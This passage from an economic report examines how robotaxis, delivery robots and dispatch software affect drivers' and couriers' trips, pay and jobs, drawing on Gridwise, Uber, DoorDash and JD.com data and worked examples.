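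Robotaxis seem most likely to have taken drivers' trips in Los Angeles, where drivers spent noticeably less of their time with passengers and earned less per hour. In Austin, drivers were slightly busier than a year earlier but earned 5.3% less, which suggests lower pay for the same work. Robotaxis may not have been the reason, because platforms had cut incentives per trip by 33% in Austin and by 47% nationwide.

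The late-2025 data also suggest that robotaxis may be taking the shorter trips. Drivers in the five cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour, against 2.6% fewer nationwide, according to Gridwise (2026). But their utilization, the share of time they spent with passengers, fell by only 2.5%, close to the national 2.1%, Quartz reports. These figures imply that the average trip took longer, by about 3% in the robotaxi cities and 0.5% nationwide. Slower traffic could also lengthen trips, but pay per trip rose in most of the robotaxi cities, as one would expect if drivers were left with the longer rides.

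Gridwise has data on more than 800 million trips, but its comparison is weak because San Francisco and Los Angeles differ from the rest of the country in many ways besides robotaxis. A year-on-year change also doesn't show whether drivers in these cities were already falling behind. In Los Angeles, a USC Schaeffer Center survey found financial strain among people who work in entertainment, and some of them may have started driving. More drivers would lower utilization even without Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs most of the robotaxis in these cities.

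The data could also understate the harm in other ways. Waymo served only about 120 square miles of greater Los Angeles in October 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* (2025), so a citywide average includes many drivers who rarely encountered one of its cars. San Francisco and Phoenix already had robotaxis when the comparison began, so their figures capture only the effect of adding more.

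### Lower fees and larger bonuses

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that the median platform fee in these five cities fell from $2.61 to $2.25 per trip between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, while it rose from $2.97 to $3.54 in the rest of the country. Average bonuses in the five cities rose from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip and other incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18, a net gain for drivers of $0.70 per trip.

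The change was largest in San Francisco. The median price for riders was $16.95 in both years, but the platform's fee dropped from $3.10 to $1.64, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. One possible reason is that Uber and Lyft couldn't raise prices without losing riders to Waymo and couldn't cut pay without losing drivers. In that case, competition from robotaxis temporarily moved money from the platforms to the drivers. In the simulation of New York by Castro and colleagues, the platform also protected drivers until it had enough driverless cars.

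Gridwise says it cannot separate the robotaxis' effect from other market factors. An obvious candidate is Uber's insurance costs, which fell in 2026. Uber put much of the saving back into California, where trips in Los Angeles and San Francisco then grew faster than in the rest of the country. But neither robotaxis nor the insurance saving explains well why the fee rate fell by 46% in San Francisco and only 3% in Los Angeles, since both cities are in California and robotaxis had about 15% of spending in each.

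Quarterly earnings are also an ambiguous measure, because they rise if drivers work longer hours or if occasional drivers quit and a larger share of those left work full time. In Los Angeles, Gridwise's data show drivers working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

### Separate and shared networks

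Uber thinks the effect on drivers' earnings depends mostly on whose app the robotaxis use. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, people order a Waymo through Waymo's own app. In Austin and Atlanta, they have so far been able to get one only through Uber, which sends either a driver or a robotaxi. Uber's white paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) reports that drivers' utilization and hourly earnings fell in the two Californian cities in 2025. It says that in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis shared Uber's app, trips were up and earnings had "stayed consistent".

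The reasoning is plausible. A company that relies only on robotaxis needs enough of them to meet demand on Friday night, and most of those cars also compete with drivers on Tuesday afternoon, when demand is lower. A shared network, which Uber calls a hybrid network, can use fewer robotaxis because drivers log on for the busy hours. Drivers keep more of the work, although it may be the less steady part, as in the earlier example with 30 robots.

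More cars on one app could also attract more riders. In their study of Lyft's pay guarantee, Li and colleagues found that when drivers worked more hours, people opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested. Robotaxis on a shared app might have the same effect by shortening waits. But the extra demand in the Lyft study was concentrated in a few very busy areas, where robotaxi companies would probably also want to operate.

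Uber has a commercial interest in this argument. It plans to invest $10 billion in driverless vehicles over several years, partners with more than 25 companies that develop them, and loses business when riders use Waymo's app instead. The white paper gives no data or method for its claims about earnings.

Gridwise's figures support Uber's account for late 2025, when hourly pay fell in the three cities where Waymo had its own app and held up in the two where it didn't. But they contradict it for July, when Austin had the second-largest fall of the four cities. In the same quarter, Khosrowshahi told investors that hourly earnings in Austin had outpaced the rest of the country. The figures may differ because Gridwise follows drivers on several platforms, while Uber presumably counted only earnings on its own. Even in late 2025, base pay per hour fell in Austin, so other payments must have made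 up the difference. Phoenix is a poor test because riders there could order a Waymo through either app.

A small robotaxi fleet does not obviously explain Austin's better figures. Austin had only about 100 Waymos in mid-2025, The Rideshare Guy noted, while Los Angeles had more than 600 that October. But the Austin metropolitan area has about 2.5 million people and the Los Angeles area about 13 million, so the fleets were similar relative to population, at about 40 and 46 cars per million residents. YipitData estimated that driverless cars provided 20% of Uber's Austin rides in the last week of March 2025, according to TipRanks' *Google-Backed Waymo (GOOGL) Is Quickly Gaining Market Share in Austin*, though that was the service's first month, when many riders were probably trying it out.

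A better explanation for the steady hourly earnings is that Uber limited the number of drivers. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that Uber has been recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, which Khosrowshahi said was partly to protect earnings. When fewer drivers share the trips, hourly earnings can stay steady even if the platform buys less work from people. Similarly, couriers' hourly pay rose in New York while many fewer of them were working.

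Growth in total trips doesn't show how robotaxis affect drivers either. Khosrowshahi said in November 2025 that growth in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was more than twice that in the rest of the US, but that it was too soon to tell whether robotaxis were the cause. He didn't exclude the robotaxis' own trips. If a city's trips grow by 20% and robotaxis carry 20% of the new total, drivers have 4% fewer trips than before. Robotaxi companies may also have chosen cities that were already growing quickly.

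Drivers report much larger losses. Some veteran drivers in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen by 30 to 40% in a year. Atlanta's drivers' union says its members are getting fewer fares and waiting longer, but it has no aggregated data. Its representative Liza Ramsey accepted that gas and insurance costs could be part of the problem. Drivers who lost the most are the most likely to speak up, so these reports may overstate the typical loss. But a citywide average could also miss larger losses among drivers who depended on downtown rides.

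Better evidence may come as Waymo and Uber separate their networks. Waymo left Uber's app in Phoenix in June 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*) and will launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). If sharing an app protects drivers, hourly earnings in Phoenix should fall behind those in Austin and Atlanta until 2028. Researchers would need to know how many robotaxis and drivers each city had, because Uber will be free to bring in other robotaxi companies and might recruit more drivers.

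### One car, four drivers

One driverless car in California does the work of about four drivers, according to Uber's white paper. A rideshare commentator told The Urban Legend (2026) that a Waymo does the work of three to four because it can drive 22 hours a day.

One robotaxi perhaps does the work of four typical Californian drivers, but those drivers are probably part-time. Robotaxis on Uber's app often make between 25 and 32 trips a day, or about 175 to 224 a week. A quarter of that is 44 to 56 trips, which would take a driver who makes two trips an hour 22 to 28 hours. Worldwide, 61% of Uber's drivers and couriers use the app for less than 20 hours a week. One robotaxi therefore does the work of only two or three people working 40 hours a week.

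By this kind of count, even a slow delivery robot can seem to replace several people, because the average American courier spends only about four hours a week on deliveries, enough time for about 11. Serve's robots make an estimated three to six deliveries a day, or 21 to 42 a week. One robot therefore makes as many deliveries as two to four average couriers, who together work 8 to 16 hours a week.

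Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week in early 2026, which equals the work of 8,000 drivers at 50 trips a week each. The number of those rides that drivers lost depends on how many passengers would otherwise have hired a driver.

### New trips or replaced trips

Market shares can't show how robotaxis affect driver earnings. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) uses card payments to track ride-hailing spending in San Francisco. Waymo had just over 14% of that spending in early January 2025. Uber's share had fallen from 63% at the end of 2023 to under 55%, and Lyft's from 35% to 31%. The firm concludes that Waymo took share mostly from Uber.

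But the shares could be the same even if nobody had given up an Uber ride. Suppose riders spend $63 on Uber and $35 on Lyft, then start spending another $16 on Waymo. Waymo's share is now 14%, Uber's is 55% and Lyft's is 31%, although Uber and Lyft still receive as much money as before.

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tracks individual riders through their emailed receipts. It compares 268 established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who first used Waymo's app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it.

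| Average rides per person, January to June | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo adopters, Uber only | 18.6 | 16.0 | −13.8% |
| Waymo adopters, all services | 22.8 | 25.3 | +11% |
| Non-adopters, Uber only | 10.8 | 9.4 | −13.2% |
| Non-adopters, all services | 12.9 | 11.4 | −12% |

Uber rides fell by almost the same percentage in both groups, so Waymo seems to have taken very few rides from Uber. If the adopters' total had fallen by 12% like everyone else's, they would have taken about 20 rides in 2026 instead of 25. They took a little over nine Waymo and Lyft rides combined. Even if they had stopped using Lyft, more than half of their Waymo rides would have been rides they would not otherwise have taken.

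These results are hard to interpret because people chose whether to try Waymo. Someone who starts a new job across town or begins going out more will take more rides and is also more likely to try a new service. Without Waymo, that person might have taken more Uber rides in 2026, so Waymo may have replaced rides that Uber would otherwise have gained. The adopters were also unusually heavy users, and a modest loss of Uber rides could easily go undetected among only 268 people. YipitData describes the results as associations.

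Even if every robotaxi ride were an additional trip, drivers would keep the trips they had but gain none. They would gain trips only if some people took a robotaxi one way and rode with a driver the other, or started using ride-hailing because of robotaxis and then rode with drivers too. If robotaxis carry 15% of all trips, the total has to grow by about 18% for drivers to have as many trips as before.

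Any extra rides so far have probably come more from curiosity, comfort or privacy than from low prices. Uber acknowledges in its white paper that driverless cars have not yet made rides more affordable. According to an S&P Global projection in Gridwise's 2026 report, robotaxis would have to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for rides with a driver. Such a large price cut could attract many more passengers, but it would also draw existing passengers away from drivers much faster.

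Some passengers in China have already seen prices like that. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), an interview study, one rider said that a trip costing about 30 yuan by taxi cost only seven or eight with Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Another had received coupons for 30 or 40% off. A discount of three-quarters off the full fare would be a very good test of how riders respond, but promotional prices may not last, and the interviews cover passengers' motives, not drivers' incomes. Trip and pay records from a city such as Wuhan, where robotaxis also operate, would be more useful here than further data from Austin.

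### How delivery differs

A robotaxi replaces nearly all of the driver's work on a trip because passengers get in and out by themselves. With a delivery robot, people still have to load the order and take it out on arrival.

Robotaxis also drive at the speed of traffic and can cross a city. That lets one car make 25 or more trips a day, several times as many as a Serve robot, and compete with drivers for a wide range of journeys. Delivery robots mostly make short trips, so each one should take less work from couriers than a robotaxi takes from drivers.

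Automation can cut the price of a ride much more than the total price of a food order, which is why the break-even elasticity was about 3.6 for rides and 9.4 for food orders. Even if robotaxis create enough new trips to make up for the ones they take from drivers, delivery robots may not do the same for couriers.

DoorDash uses both couriers and robots, so its couriers are in a position like that of Uber's drivers in Austin, not those in Los Angeles. They might benefit if DoorDash responds to robots by signing up fewer couriers. In San Francisco, drivers may have gained from competition between Waymo and the platforms, but couriers have no similar competition to benefit from as long as robots deliver through the same platforms they do.

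Robotaxis can also hurt couriers in cities without delivery robots, by pushing rideshare drivers into delivery work. The Rideshare Guy expects some drivers to respond to Waymo this way. Workers move between the two kinds of work when pay changes. Khosrowshahi said in August 2026 that new competition among food apps in Brazil had drawn motorcyclists away from carrying passengers and made them considerably more expensive to recruit.

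Where robotaxis spread, drivers would instead move from ride-hailing to delivery. In the hypothetical town with 1,000 orders, couriers spent 600 hours online in an evening and earned $15 an hour. If former ride-hailing drivers add another 60 hours and the number of orders stays the same, average earnings fall to $13.64 an hour and utilization drops from 58% to 53%. Gridwise's averages for ride-hailing wouldn't include this loss. They might even rise, because the remaining drivers would share the trips with fewer people.

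## What couriers do that machines do not

Besides traveling with the food, couriers collect and check orders, look for entrances, climb stairs and sort out mistakes. These tasks protect couriers' work only if a courier has to do them. Where machines deliver, restaurant staff and customers have so far taken over most of these tasks without pay from the platform. Machines also create some jobs, but probably far fewer than they could replace.

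### Eleven minutes in a tower

The most detailed timings come from deliveries of parcels and office supplies. *Delivery Process for an Office Building in the Seattle Central Business District* (Kim, Boyle and Goodchild, 2018) reports on 31 deliveries to a 62-floor building. Observers with tablets followed each delivery and timed every task from parking to driving away. The table adds up the average task times for someone who parks on the street, carries the goods by hand and uses the passenger elevator.

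| Task | Average time | If a robot stops at the curb |
|---|---|---|
| Park, get out, get back in | 75 seconds | Nobody has to do it |
| Take the goods out of the vehicle | 51 seconds | The customer does it |
| Walk and ride elevators, both ways | 403 seconds | The customer does it |
| Hand over the goods and get a signature | 112 seconds | Mostly unnecessary |

The total is nearly 11 minutes, a rough figure because few workers did every task and a bag of food takes less time to hand over than a box of office supplies. But walking and elevator rides alone take more than six minutes, and a robot that stops at the curb leaves both to the customer.

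A customer who has to go downstairs and unload the machine spends about seven and a half minutes fetching the order. At $14.66 an hour, the average courier's pay, that time is worth about $1.85. In the main break-even example, a machine delivery saved the customer $4, so the net saving would be $2.15. Couriers would then carry about 823 orders instead of 843, because robot delivery would attract fewer extra orders for them to share. At a suburban house, the customer may only have to walk to the end of the driveway.

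Individual times also varied widely around the averages. Getting a signature took between three seconds and almost seven minutes, and one freight elevator ride took eight minutes. Workers who used the loading bay had to leave a government ID with a guard to get an elevator fob. Some offices had an intercom, some had a receptionist, and in others the worker had to find the recipient. Engineers have to prepare a robot for each of these cases, which a person can work out on the spot.

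Kim and colleagues saw about 3% of deliveries fail. Urban Freight Lab (2018), a research group in Seattle, puts the failure rate for first delivery attempts in cities at 8 to 10%. Meal deliveries probably fail less often, since the customer is usually waiting.

Couriers can also save much of this time without robots. Drivers spent an average of 20 minutes in the Seattle Municipal Tower, including 12.2 minutes riding freight elevators and walking door to door, according to Urban Freight Lab's *The Final 50 Feet Urban Goods Delivery System* (2023). The lab reports that delivery time in the tower fell by 78% when it tested parcel lockers there, with recipients collecting their own parcels. Lockers let one courier serve many more people, but they reduce the courier hours needed for a given number of parcels.

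Couriers who drive have to find parking, which small robots largely avoid. In the delivery routes simulated in *Does Parking Matter?* (2021), a driver in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, spent 77% of the time looking for a space. Planning routes to allow for the search, with fewer stops and more walking, cut the total time by 48%. Good planning therefore reduces robots' advantage over drivers, and their advantage over couriers on bikes is probably smaller still.

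### Who does the rest of the job

*Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) examines what happens to a driver's other tasks when the car drives itself. The researchers, from George Washington University, took 11 rides in driverless taxis, interviewed 13 experts and used two detailed studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. They divided the service into nine functions.

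Ride-hailing drivers take part in five tasks: cleaning and refueling, helping passengers, answering questions, driving, and dealing with incidents. A driverless car takes over only the driving. Technicians clean and refuel it, remote assistants monitor it and answer questions, and field agents go out to flat tires and accidents. Some vehicles have automatic ramps, but nobody in the car helps a passenger who has trouble getting in.

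The same approach works for a meal that DoorDash's road robot, Dot, delivers.

| Task | Courier delivery | Dot delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the food | Courier | Robot |
| Check the order | Restaurant and courier | Restaurant |
| Load the food | Courier | Usually restaurant staff |
| Travel and park | Courier | Robot |
| Find the door, climb the stairs | Courier | Customer comes out |
| Hand over the food | Courier | Customer takes it out |
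| Deal with a breakdown on the way | Courier | Field staff |
| Clean, charge and repair the vehicle | Courier, without pay | Paid staff |

The robot takes over the traveling and waiting, which probably take up most of a courier's paid time on a suburban delivery. DoorDash's scale weighs the bag to help restaurants confirm that an order is accurate, according to Restaurant Dive. Restaurants and customers do the remaining tasks for free, so those tasks create no paid work for couriers.

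Looking after the vehicle is the exception, because a robot company has to pay someone to do it. This creates jobs, but they are at a depot.

DoorDash's delivery robot, Dot, had no remote operation when the company announced it in 2025, so DoorDash would have to send nearby field staff to a robot in trouble, according to Klebanov (2025). Dot weighs 350 pounds, so a passerby couldn't easily move it.

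### Sharing deliveries or sorting orders

Optimists and pessimists about partial automation often have different arrangements in mind. In one, a courier and a machine share each delivery. The machine might drive while the courier loads the order or carries it upstairs, so every order still needs a courier, but each courier can handle more orders. In the other, the platform gives the easy orders entirely to machines and leaves the rest to couriers.

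Machines can reduce courier work by the same amount whether they do a third of every delivery or carry a third of the orders. Suppose a platform has 1,000 orders, each of which takes a courier 21 minutes, and machines take over a third of the work at half the cost. The results below assume the same $30 bill, $8 delivery cost and elasticity of 2 as before, with the whole saving passed on to customers.

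| | Before | Shared deliveries | Sorted orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 1,000 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| Orders that need a courier | 1,000 | 1,089 | 726 |
| Courier minutes on each of those | 21 | 14 | 21 |
| Courier hours on a job | 350 | 254 | 254 |

Couriers who share deliveries with machines handle 50% more orders per hour, but their total hours still fall by 27%. Their hours would hold steady only if orders grew by half, which would take an elasticity of about 11. So couriers can lose hours even when the machines can't complete deliveries without them.

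The tasks that machines leave to couriers may protect couriers' bargaining power. If every order includes such a task, the platform can't deliver anything when couriers log off, however many machines it owns. If the platform instead splits orders between couriers and machines, it can still deliver the third that machines carry. But the protection lasts only while couriers are the cheapest people to do those tasks, and a cook who is already next to the food may be cheaper.

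DoorDash has mostly chosen to divide orders between couriers and machines. When it introduced six sidewalk robots in California in 2017, it said they suited small, short-distance orders and that it would not phase out its couriers (Fortune, 2017). Its dispatch software still assigns each order to either a courier or a machine. In Liu and colleagues' Hong Kong model, couriers and drones come closer to sharing deliveries, because each drone delivery needs a courier at both ends.

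Sorting orders between robots and couriers can also leave couriers with harder ones. If robots take the deliveries to houses with driveways, more of the couriers' remaining orders will be to towers. A $9 order that takes 21 minutes pays about $26 per active hour. If getting through a building adds ten minutes that the platform didn't include in its estimate, the rate falls to about $17.

### Robots that climb stairs

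Stairs are a good test of how long couriers will keep the remaining tasks, because wheeled robots can't climb them. The British parcel company Evri and the Japanese company Refined Robotics are testing a two-legged robot in Barnsley, in northern England. The robot can avoid obstacles and climb stairs, according to TechRadar's *Evri trials the UK’s first two-legged robot courier*. Evri says the robot will support couriers rather than replace them.

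That could be true for as long as a person drives the van. The courier and the robot might share the delivery, with the courier driving and the robot going to the door. But a driverless van carrying a robot that walks to the door could make the delivery without a courier. The two technologies together therefore threaten couriers' jobs more than either does alone.

A robot that can climb stairs still couldn't finish every delivery. In the Seattle tower, it would also have had to call an elevator, get past a guard checking IDs and find the right person on an unfamiliar floor. Building owners could solve some of these problems by giving robots electronic passes. Evri could make its trial much more informative by publishing how often the robot reaches the right door without help, how long it takes, and how many people accompany or supervise it.

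Loading may not remain a human task either. A two-armed, wheeled robot from the California startup Dyna Robotics moved laundry from washer to shelf during an hour-long autonomous demonstration, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. It folded towels and tried again when it failed to grasp something. Picking up a paper bag and putting it in a box looks easier, although a restaurant at dinnertime is more crowded than a laundry room.

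A company can also redesign the machine or the building so that nobody has to do the task. *Media Monitor* reports that DoorDash designed its drone's packaging, loading system and kitchen handoffs before the aircraft. Gil says the company also plans handoff systems for drive-throughs, rooftops and restaurants' back doors. A hatch in a restaurant wall could remove the need for a loader without adding a robot arm.

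### Loading, closing doors and remote help

In DoorDash's Phoenix-area pilot, the courier in Mesa earned about $5 for a five-minute loading job, or $60 per active hour. Another courier, in nearby Scottsdale, drove only a quarter of a mile for the same amount, Gil reports. The Mesa rate is far above the average of about $25 per active hour, but couriers can't fill an hour with such jobs unless many robots are waiting nearby. If a robot takes an order that would have paid a courier $9.39, the loading job replaces only about half of that pay.

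Couriers were unsure about the arrangement. The Mesa courier had expected restaurant staff to load the robot and wondered how sending her could be efficient, according to 凤凰网科技's *美外卖平台DoorDash让骑手给配送机器人“装货”，5分钟支付5美元* (2026). Another courier normally declined $5 orders but took one out of curiosity.

Robert Bruno, a labor professor at the University of Illinois, thinks restaurants with many robot orders might want to leave the loading to DoorDash's couriers, who don't get employees' hourly pay and benefits (Labor Education Program's *Professor Bruno quoted in Business Insider*). At the pilot's prices, this would save a restaurant money only if DoorDash paid the courier. Five minutes of an employee's time at $15 an hour costs $1.25, a quarter of what the courier received, and the employee is already at the restaurant.

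Couriers earn about $11 each time they close the door of a Waymo robotaxi, according to the newsletter Wyde. The job exists because passengers sometimes leave a door open and the car can't shut it. Waymo has said that upgraded vehicles will close their own doors, 凤凰网科技 reports, so this work may disappear. Waymo also takes some deliveries away from couriers, because its cars carry some DoorDash orders in the Phoenix area under a partnership that Fortune (2026) describes.

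Remote assistance and field support are steadier jobs. In driverless taxis, a remote assistant views the car's camera feeds and responds to its requests for help, usually within a couple of seconds. But Kaplan and colleagues expect each assistant to handle more vehicles as the technology improves. Many of the field agents had been safety drivers, who sit in test vehicles to take over if the software fails.

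The taxi study does not give a ratio of vehicles to assistants or estimate how many jobs automation creates or destroys. A later paper, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026), argues that researchers should study how companies regroup tasks into new roles across the whole service. This advice is useful for delivery, where a platform could combine cleaning, loading and rescue into one full-time job or split them into hundreds of five-minute gigs.

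### Paid recordings for training AI

Couriers can also earn money by producing data for AI. In March 2026, DoorDash launched Tasks, an app that pays them for videos, photos and audio. They can film household chores or record conversations in other languages, according to *DoorDash workers now training the robots that may replace them* (2026). DoorDash offers it in selected parts of the United States but not in California, New York, Seattle or Colorado. New York City and Seattle both set minimum pay for couriers, which may be part of the reason.

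Other tasks draw on couriers' local knowledge, such as scanning store shelves or photographing menus and restaurant entrances. The Daily Dot suggests that pictures of entrances could train delivery robots. DoorDash doesn't say so, but it does say that the chore videos and recordings help AI and robots understand the physical world.

The pay is a few dollars per clip, according to Wyde, which also reports that DoorDash sells the data to technology, retail and hospitality companies. The pay is hard to convert to an hourly rate without knowing how long a clip takes and how often DoorDash rejects one.

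Filming chores has little to do with delivery, so couriers who do it compete with anyone who has a phone and a kitchen. Hadid (2026) reports in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* that AI companies already pay people across India to film themselves doing housework. Companies can buy dishwashing videos wherever wages are low, whereas they need someone in Phoenix to photograph a restaurant there.

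Recording training data for robots may also provide only a modest amount of work. *JD.com Unveils Robotics Strategy at World Robot Conference* (2026) reports that the Chinese retailer wants to collect more than 10 million hours of it in two years. Recording all of that as a separate job would employ about 2,500 people full-time for two years. Divided among DoorDash's 8 million American couriers, it would come to 75 minutes each. JD plans to collect the data in its own shops, warehouses and deliveries, where staff could record their normal work without creating any new jobs.

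### JD.com's plan for 700,000 workers

At a business forum in June 2026, JD's founder, Richard Liu, predicted that robots would make all deliveries and that the company would no longer need delivery workers. He said he didn't want JD's 700,000 workers to lose their jobs or income, according to TechNode's *JD.com founder says delivery workers will no longer be needed in future* (2026). Under the "Nirvana Plan", JD would retrain them at 120 schools in skills such as repairing and maintaining robots.

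The Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily reports that the 700,000 workers include warehouse workers and parcel sorters as well as couriers. It also confirms that JD wants more than 10,000 robot repair specialists within three years, about 1.4% of the 700,000. Canadian HR Reporter's *JD.com founder says robots could replace all 700,000 delivery workers* (2026) describes the 10,000 as a target for converting existing workers. But Workers' Daily calls it a recruitment plan, so some of the jobs could go to people who have never worked as couriers.

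JD already runs a two-year robotics program with Beijing Polytechnic University, and all 21 students in its first class can be hired directly if they pass, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Targeted Education Program for Embodied Intelligence Robots Launched* (2026). Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence* reports that JD's own training center, which opened in September 2025, had trained hundreds of robot repair engineers by about June 2026. Retraining 700,000 people would mean about 5,800 at each of the 120 schools.

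In August, JD then announced a larger goal of supporting the creation of more than 100,000 jobs for robot service engineers over five years. That is about 14% of 700,000, but the service would cover more than 100 countries, and the jobs may not all be at JD.

The number of repair jobs depends on how many machines one technician can look after. JD's logistics company plans to buy three million robots, one million driverless vehicles and 100,000 drones over five years, according to TechNode (2025). The table divides those 4.1 million machines among different numbers of technicians.

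| Technicians | Share of the 700,000 workers | Machines per technician |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 410 |
| 100,000 | 14% | 41 |
| 700,000 | 100% | 6 |

One technician might maintain dozens of machines, according to 观察者网's *刘强东：未来不需要快递员，将送70万快递员学修机器人* (2026). If each technician maintained 40, JD's planned fleet would need about 102,500 technicians, close to the larger goal. But if each machine replaced one worker, JD would create one repair job for every 40 jobs it eliminated, so replacing all 700,000 workers would create only 17,500 repair jobs.

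JD's technicians will also repair other companies' robots. According to TechNode (2026), its "robot ambulance" service began in Beijing in April 2026 and covers humanoid robots, four-legged robots and AI companions. This market is still small. According to one forecast in Workers' Daily, about 28,000 humanoid robots will be sold in China in 2026. At 40 robots per technician, they would require about 700 technicians.

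Workers' Daily reported in July that JD had not disclosed how long the retraining courses would last, how it would certify graduates or what it would pay trainees. 观察者网 notes that some experienced couriers earn more than ordinary technicians, so moving to a technician's job could mean a pay cut. Liu gave no date for the end of human delivery. In China, driverless vehicles and drones still deliver mainly on campuses, in business parks and in remote areas, and the country's express delivery association expects parcel volumes to keep growing.

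Liu had told staff in May that JD would not dismiss any front-line worker whom a robot replaced (若风, 2026, *刘强东：将来根本不需要快递员 送70万兄弟去培训*). The promise doesn't protect people who would have looked for a job there later, so JD could keep it and still employ far fewer people. If a tenth of the workers left each year and JD didn't replace them, the workforce would halve in less than seven years.

Uber is less optimistic about new jobs. It expects driverless vehicles to create work in fleet management, maintenance, remote operations and oversight, but calls these positions "unlikely to absorb the majority of affected drivers". This is more credible because it doesn't help Uber's case for robotaxis. Uber has no direct equivalent of JD's promise to its employees, since most of its drivers and couriers are self-employed.

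Even couriers who could learn the new jobs may not be able to take them. Remote assistants and field agents need specialized training, according to George Washington University's *Systems Engineering Team Reveals How Automated Vehicles Are Transforming Labor* (2023). A depot also needs people on fixed shifts, while the average American courier delivers for only about four hours a week. A full-time repair job would be a poor replacement for someone who delivers dinners on Tuesday nights after the children are asleep.

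## How AI in dispatch and pay changes courier work

Robots and drones affect couriers only where the machines operate, but nearly every courier already works with software that assigns orders, sets pay and predicts how long each delivery will take. When this software improves, couriers complete more deliveries per hour, so platforms need fewer courier hours for the same number of orders. Couriers earn more per hour only if pay per delivery doesn't fall enough to offset the extra deliveries and they don't spend the saved time waiting for another offer.

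### From an order to an offer

If dispatch software sends a courier too early, the courier has to wait at the restaurant, and if it sends one too late, the food gets cold. Waiting before assigning a courier sometimes helps. *Emerging Optimization Problems for Distribution in Same-day Delivery* (2024) describes a method that delays the assignment to learn more about when the food will be ready and which other orders are coming in.

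*When to Match* (2026) tests this kind of timing on two months of orders from a Shanghai platform in 2015. Every minute, the software either sends out the orders it has collected or holds them in case better combinations turn up. The customer's deadline stays the same, so holding an order for four minutes leaves the courier four minutes less to deliver it.

In records that Meituan released to researchers, couriers received the first offer for an order an average of about four minutes after it was placed, according to *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling* (2025). Between noon and 1 p.m., about 200 orders came in every minute, so even a short delay gives the software hundreds of orders to combine.

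*Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) explains that DoorDash and Grubhub show couriers one order at a time, while Instacart shows them a list. If nobody accepts an Instacart order for a while, the company adds a "Pay Boost".

Raising an offer step by step helps a platform find the lowest pay that a courier will accept. Suppose the offer for an order starts at $5 and rises by $1 every few minutes. On a busy night it might reach $8, but when many couriers are waiting, one of them will probably take it at $5. When work is scarce, couriers may therefore earn less per order as well as get fewer orders. On American food apps, couriers often see the tip before deciding, so a generous tip can save the platform from raising its own offer.

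### What batching saves

Suppose a courier takes 21 minutes to deliver one meal: four to reach the restaurant, five waiting there, nine traveling to the customer and three handing over the food. Another customer of the same restaurant lives four minutes beyond the first. Taking that order on the same trip adds seven minutes, so the courier delivers both meals in 28 minutes instead of 42.

The average American courier receives $5.20 from the platform and a $4.19 tip per order, so two separate deliveries bring in $18.78, or about $27 per active hour. If the platform combines the two orders in a batch and still pays $5.20 for each, the courier makes about $40 per active hour. But the platform could cut its payment for the two orders from $10.40 to $4.14, and the courier would still make about $27 per active hour because both customers tip.

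It is hard to find out which of these happens in practice. The Meituan records cover 654,343 offers to 4,955 couriers over eight days in October 2022 and show whether the courier accepted each one. They don't include pay, and Meituan doesn't publish its pay formula, so *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* (2025) had to estimate pay from reported averages. The records therefore can't show whether batching made couriers better off.

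In simulations for *Analysis of Transshipment in Three-Sided Meal Delivery Services via Microhubs* (2024), which based travel speeds on the movements of Meituan's couriers, larger batches of orders reduced the distance couriers traveled but consistently made customers wait longer. If slower deliveries put customers off, couriers lose those orders as well as the hours of work that batching saves.

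### Who gains when deliveries get faster

Suppose better dispatch cuts the average courier time per order by 20%, from 21 minutes to 16.8, in the hypothetical town with 1,000 orders in an evening. The effect on couriers depends on what happens to orders, pay and the number of couriers online.

| | Orders | Pay per order | Hours on a job | Hours online | Earnings per hour online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
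| Before | 1,000 | $9.00 | 350 | 600 | $15.00 |
| Everyone stays online | 1,000 | $9.00 | 280 | 600 | $15.00 |
| Couriers spend less time online | 1,000 | $9.00 | 280 | 480 | $18.75 |
| The same, but the platform cuts pay | 1,000 | $7.20 | 280 | 480 | $15.00 |
| Orders grow by 25% | 1,250 | $9.00 | 350 | 600 | $18.75 |

If every courier stays online, faster deliveries only add 70 hours of waiting. Couriers gain if the platform limits how many of them can log in, as New York's platforms did, or if orders grow enough to fill that time. But where anyone can join, $18.75 an hour will attract more couriers until earnings fall back toward $15.

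Cheaper delivery could bring in some of the extra orders. In the main break-even example, delivery accounts for $8 of a $30 bill. If courier time and pay per order both fall by 20%, and customers get the whole saving, the bill falls by $1.60, or 5.3%. Orders would have to grow by 25% to keep courier hours steady, which would require a price elasticity of about 4.7. With an elasticity of 2, orders would grow by about 11%, and courier hours would still fall by about 11%.

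The threshold of 4.7 is the same as for robots that carry 20% of orders and cost nothing to run, because good software also saves courier time at almost no cost per order. For robots that cost half as much as a courier, the threshold is twice as high. Still, all but the highest of the elasticity estimates from Seattle and New York are below 4.7.

### Faster parking and the missing orders

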